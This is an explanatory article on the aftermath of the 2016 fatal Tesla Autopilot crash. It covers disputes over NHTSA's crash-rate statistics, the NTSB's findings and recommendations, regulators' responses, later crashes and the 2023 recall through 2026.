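The bottom two rows contain 18 crashes from before Autosteer was installed but no "before" miles, which is impossible because the cars that crashed must have been driven. NHTSA seems to have assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither reading were sold with Autosteer, which was probably true of most of them. But it also counted no "before" miles for the 14,260 cars with only a later reading, despite counting 15 "before" crashes among them. Including crashes without the matching miles makes the "before" crash rate too high.

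These two groups account for much of the 40 percent drop. Without them, the remaining cars had 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before Autosteer and 109 in 116.1 million miles after. Their rate fell 11 percent, from 1.05 to 0.94 crashes per million miles.

That smaller drop is not reliable either, because of the 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings. Autosteer arrived somewhere in the gap, so some of those miles belong to "before" and the rest to "after". NHTSA counted them in neither. The gap is 2.6 times as large as the group's recorded "before" mileage, or about 59 million miles. The result for this group depends almost entirely on where those miles go:

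| Treatment of the 59 million miles | Crashes per million miles before | Crashes per million miles after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as NHTSA did | 1.59 | 0.71 | 55% fall |
| All assigned to "after" | 1.59 | 0.37 | 77% fall |
| Split evenly | 0.69 | 0.49 | 30% fall |
| All assigned to "before" | 0.44 | 0.71 | 61% rise |

The two rates would be equal if about 71 percent of the missing miles came before installation. Quality Control Systems argued that most of the missing miles were "before" miles, because the gap was concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded "before" miles. That pattern makes a large undercount of "before" miles likely, but it does not show when in the gap each car received Autosteer. The company called the whole 40 percent reduction an "artifact" of the missing data. The data do not support the figure but do not rule out a real fall in this group's crash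 rate.

### The cars with complete data

For 5,714 cars, the odometer readings before and after installation were identical, so the exact mileage at installation is known. Their crash rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

This is the only group for which both rates can be calculated without guessing, but it includes only 13 percent of the cars and is not a random sample. The number of crashes is also small, with 32 before and 64 after. If crashes are treated as independent random events, the 95 percent interval for the increase in the crash rate is about 4 to 140 percent, which barely excludes no change.

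Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how the odds of a crash vary with several factors. After adjusting for mileage, it found that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer installed, with a 95 percent interval of 1.57 to 3.8. But in the same model, cars driven farther were less likely to crash, which makes little sense. This could be because a crash takes a car off the road, so it covers fewer miles, or because the data were wrong. Quality Control Systems said it could not judge how trustworthy the data were.

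It raised two further doubts:

- **Scrapped cars.** The data included only cars that eventually received Autosteer. A car wrecked beyond repair before then would be missing, along with its crash. This would make the "before" rate too low and could produce a false rise.
- **Unreported crashes.** It was unclear how Tesla would have learned of every airbag crash, especially a severe one in a rural area, like Brown's.

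The 59 percent rise is therefore weak evidence that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. It is mainly useful as a check on NHTSA's result, because NHTSA reported a drop, not the rise seen in the cars with the best mileage data.

Insurance claims offer some independent evidence. A 2018 Highway Loss Data Institute study, cited by Quality Control Systems, found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled. It found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. The 13 percent reduction is much smaller than the disputed 40 percent, and this study also compares cars by whether they had Autopilot, not by whether it was on.

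### Tesla's and NHTSA's replies

Tesla responded that Quality Control Systems had "dismissed the data from all but 5,714 vehicles". Electrek's *Claim that Tesla's crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* includes the full statement and also sides with NHTSA. Whitfield replied, "We dismissed nothing," in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. His report did account for all 43,781 cars. It based the 59 percent figure on the 5,714 but showed what NHTSA had done with the rest.

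Tesla also said the analysis covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by 2019. That is a fair reason not to apply the 59 percent rise to newer Teslas, but it does not support the 40 percent figure, which came from the same old data. Tesla said its own figures from late 2018, covering about two billion miles, showed fewer accidents among drivers using Autopilot. Those figures had the same bias toward easier roads as its earlier comparison of death rates. Tesla also quoted NHTSA's statement that the agency had not identified any defects, but left out the agency's caveat.

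NHTSA said in February 2019 that it was reviewing the critique "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate". A month later it did not answer written questions from Wolfe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, offered Insurance Journal the charitable explanation that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that became more important than anyone intended.

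A similar dispute is under way over Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims. They objected that Tesla had compared airbag crashes in its own cars with a federal count of crashes that required a tow, which includes many milder crashes. They also urged NHTSA to make companies report the miles their cars drive, which its crash reporting still does not require.

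## The NTSB's findings and what became of its recommendations

The NTSB adopted its report on September 12, 2017, eight months after NHTSA closed its defect investigation. It determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation", because of which he did not react to the truck. It named Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor, finding that the design added to his overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance and warnings.

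In a statement issued through a law firm the day before the board met, Brown's family rejected the claim that the car had killed him. The statement does not directly contradict the NTSB, which does not assign fault. Federal law bars the use of the agency's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### How this fits with NHTSA finding no defect

NHTSA and the NTSB both concluded that Autopilot and AEB had worked as designed, and that the design did not cover a truck crossing the road. NHTSA had to decide whether the cars had a safety defect that would justify a recall, while the NTSB had to explain one crash and suggest how to prevent others. The NTSB could therefore criticize a design that worked as intended and broke no rule.

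NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed about whether Tesla had done enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA had accepted Tesla's measures against misuse, including the lockout added after the crash. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's monitoring of the steering wheel "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". NHTSA responded that it would review the board's findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board* (2017).

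### Limiting where Autopilot works

The NTSB argued that software, not the driver, should keep an automated system within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. The car could already identify the type of road from GPS, commercial map data and speed signs read by its camera, so Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable on roads with cross traffic, such as US-27A, but it left the choice to drivers.

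Such a limit would have made Brown do the steering himself on the road where he died. Automatic emergency braking would still not have detected the truck, but a driver who is steering has to look at the road much more often. The limit would not have guaranteed that he saw the truck in time, because people also get distracted when driving manually.

### Why steering torque is a poor measure of attention

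The NTSB called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. It also cited decades of research showing that people are bad at passively watching a machine that usually works, as drivers must do with a Level 2 system.

The NTSB listed Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo models that, like Tesla's, relied on steering-wheel torque to monitor the driver. As an alternative, it described the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which tracked the driver's head position with a small infrared camera on the steering column. A camera gives more direct evidence of where a driver is looking, but two later crashes in Fords showed that it can also be wrong.

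### Hart on the name and on stopping in the road

Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report but added his own statement, which the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart wrote that the crash showed what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can", without enough thought about how people will use it. He argued that few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget or ignore it.

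He also objected to the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is on, but ordinary drivers might conclude that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". The NTSB made no recommendation about names. It later testified to the Senate that "Autopilot", Nissan's "ProPilot" and Volvo's "Pilot Assist" could all add to public confusion (NTSB, 2019).

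Hart also worried about what happens when a driver ignores every warning. In that case, Brown's car would have slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Hart said drivers often hit stopped traffic on interstates even after a mile or two of warning signs, and there are no signs before a car that stops by itself. He was unsure whether stopping was better or worse than letting the car continue with an unresponsive driver. He suggested that if a system had no "graceful exit", perhaps nobody should use it in that situation.

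### The seven recommendations

The NTSB issued seven new recommendations to four groups of recipients.

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | US Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand crashes involving automation | Partly carried out; closed as unacceptable and superseded |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions they were designed for | Refused; apparently still open |
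| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use those data definitions as a benchmark for what new cars record | Not carried out; closed as unacceptable and superseded |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Standardize data reporting, and require reports of crashes and of miles driven on automation | Partly carried out; closed as unacceptable and superseded |
| H-17-41 | Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo | Limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Not carried out by Tesla; apparently still open |
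| H-17-42 | The same six carmakers | Find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged | Partly carried out; open, with five acceptable responses and one unacceptable |
| H-17-43 | Two carmakers' trade associations | Tell members why such limits matter | Closed in September 2024 |

Some of these statuses are uncertain. NHTSA listed H-17-38 as open in June 2026, but its list was out of date and still included five recommendations that the NTSB had closed that March. The NTSB's letters about those closures do not mention H-17-38, so it probably remains open. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date for H-17-43 but not whether the associations carried out the recommendation.

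The NTSB also repeated two recommendations from 2013 for radio systems that let vehicles broadcast their position and speed to each other. These could have alerted Brown's car to the truck that its camera and radar missed. NHTSA had proposed in January 2017 to require the technology in new light vehicles, but not in heavy trucks like the one Brown hit.

### NHTSA's refusal

In its first reply, in February 2018, NHTSA (2018) said it had "no current plans" to develop the verification method in H-17-38, but would use its defect powers if it found a pattern of failures. It asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptably answered, but the NTSB did not. NHTSA was more cooperative on the three data recommendations. It had asked SAE International to help define what cars should record, and said it would look into a standard reporting format.

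The NTSB repeated H-17-38 after a later Tesla crash, and NHTSA (2020) gave a fuller defense. It called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" for several reasons:

- A system's intended conditions include speed, weather, lighting and traffic as well as the type of road.
- Level 2 systems differ widely, and carmakers can change them through software updates.
- Federal safety standards must be objective and practicable, and no single test could cover every system.
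- If a system works only on mapped roads, NHTSA cannot easily test it on a track.

These are good reasons to doubt that one test could cover everything, but weaker reasons not to check the type of road, which was the condition that mattered in Brown's crash. The NTSB (2021) made a similar point when it told NHTSA that Level 2 systems could already determine the type of road they were on and whether it was suitable.

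NHTSA also argued that Level 2 systems "inherently rely on a fully attentive driver" to manage these conditions. The NTSB was concerned that many drivers are not as attentive as they are supposed to be when using these systems.

### Tesla's silence

Tesla said in September 2017 that it would evaluate the recommendations, KQED reported. By early 2020 it had sent no formal reply to the NTSB officials who track them. Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB* quoted an NTSB spokesman as saying "It's not the norm" and reported his statement that most recipients answer within the prescribed 90 days. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the NTSB had accepted their answers.

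On October 25, 2021, the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not responded to the board's recommendations. The other five carmakers had described what they would do, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over 'Inaction' on Safety Upgrades* (2021) reported that Homendy was "deeply concerned" by Tesla's "inaction". *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reported that she also objected to Tesla letting customers test its Full Self-Driving software on public roads before fixing the design problems behind three fatal crashes.

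In 2026, H-17-42 was still open for all six companies, including the five whose responses the NTSB considered acceptable. An "acceptable response" can be a plan, so those five have not necessarily solved the problem. The NTSB does not name the company whose response it considers unacceptable, but it is presumably Tesla.

### Delray Beach

One of those three crashes closely resembled Brown's. At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was traveling at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm's access road without coming to a full stop and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The Tesla went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and coasted another 1,680 feet. Its 50-year-old driver, who had not braked or steered away, died.

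Since 2016, Tesla had replaced Mobileye's vision system with its own and tightened the hands-on-wheel warnings. But drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and the Model 3 still did not avoid a crossing truck.

The tighter warnings could not have helped in this crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the driver switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before impact, and the car did not detect his hands for slightly less than the last eight seconds. Even the 15-second limit in the United Nations regulation would have been too long. Restricting Autopilot to certain types of road would have kept it off, so the crash is stronger evidence for H-17-41 than for shorter warning intervals.

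The NTSB was harsher this time. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot. It also listed as contributing causes Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method the NTSB had requested in H-17-38.

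The third fatal crash killed Walter Huang in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. He had been playing a game on his phone. In response to the crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse made it unreasonably dangerous (H-20-2), and to develop and require standards for driver monitoring (H-20-3 and H-20-4). NHTSA replied in June 2020 that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, but it opened one in August 2021.

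### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA partly met the request for crash data in June 2021, with Standing General Order 2021-01. The original order required companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or required a tow. NHTSA has since amended the order three times. The third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies also no longer had to report Level 2 crashes that met the criteria only because of a tow.

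From July 2021 through December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. This does not show that Teslas are more dangerous, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Tesla learns of most crashes automatically, through data its cars transmit, while Ford's system was not designed to detect them. Ford learned of one fatal crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. Other companies' crashes are therefore probably underreported.

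In H-17-40, the NTSB had also asked for the number of miles driven with automation engaged, which the order leaves out. Without those miles, nobody can calculate comparable crash rates from the data.

Federal rules also do not require cars to record whether automation was on. NHTSA planned to consider adding this requirement to its rules for crash recorders but dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to have recorders that capture the state of safety systems. In March 2026 the NTSB called the US inaction "alarming" and closed its three data recommendations, classifying the response to them as unacceptable.

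### The 2023 recall

In May 2021 Tesla began using the cabin camera in some cars to detect inattentive drivers on Autopilot. This was a step toward recommendation H-17-42, which Tesla had not formally answered. That August NHTSA opened a new investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which eventually covered about two million cars.

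NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, as it explained in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
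- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot inspired confidence but had weak controls on its use, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The problem appeared across all models and hardware versions, so the cabin camera had not solved it.

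This is close to what the NTSB had concluded in 2017, and it undermines NHTSA's earlier confidence in Tesla's protections against misuse. It does not prove that NHTSA should have found a defect then, because the agency had far fewer crashes to study.

Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 and updated their software. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In recommendation H-17-41, the NTSB had asked Tesla to block Autosteer on other roads, but the update did not do so.

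NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, and at the same time opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The evaluation requested in H-20-2 had largely happened by then, but the NTSB still listed that recommendation as open in March 2026.

### The position in 2026

The NTSB's latest recommendations on Level 2 systems came from two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Ford had already adopted much of what the NTSB had wanted in 2017, limiting hands-free driving to approved roads and using a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Both cars still hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph without braking.

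In San Antonio, Texas, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash, in three short glances that each reset the system's distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windshield.

In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to have driver monitoring that can detect repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight, to notify the manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash, and to record automation data. It asked the department for design guidelines, including maximum speeds. The NTSB did not specifically ask for limits on the type of road in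 any of the six.

In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the US and Canada, leaving only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. The next month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there, after a ruling that the term was misleading. Many older cars still have Autopilot. In September 2026, a House Democrat urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, including by drivers who fall asleep, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

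Fatal crashes have continued, but the public records often do not show what caused them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, a danger Hart had warned about. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported similar redactions after another death. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases from NHTSA's redacted records.

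A report that a system was engaged during a crash does not show that the system caused it. After a Tesla killed a woman in her Texas home in June 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).
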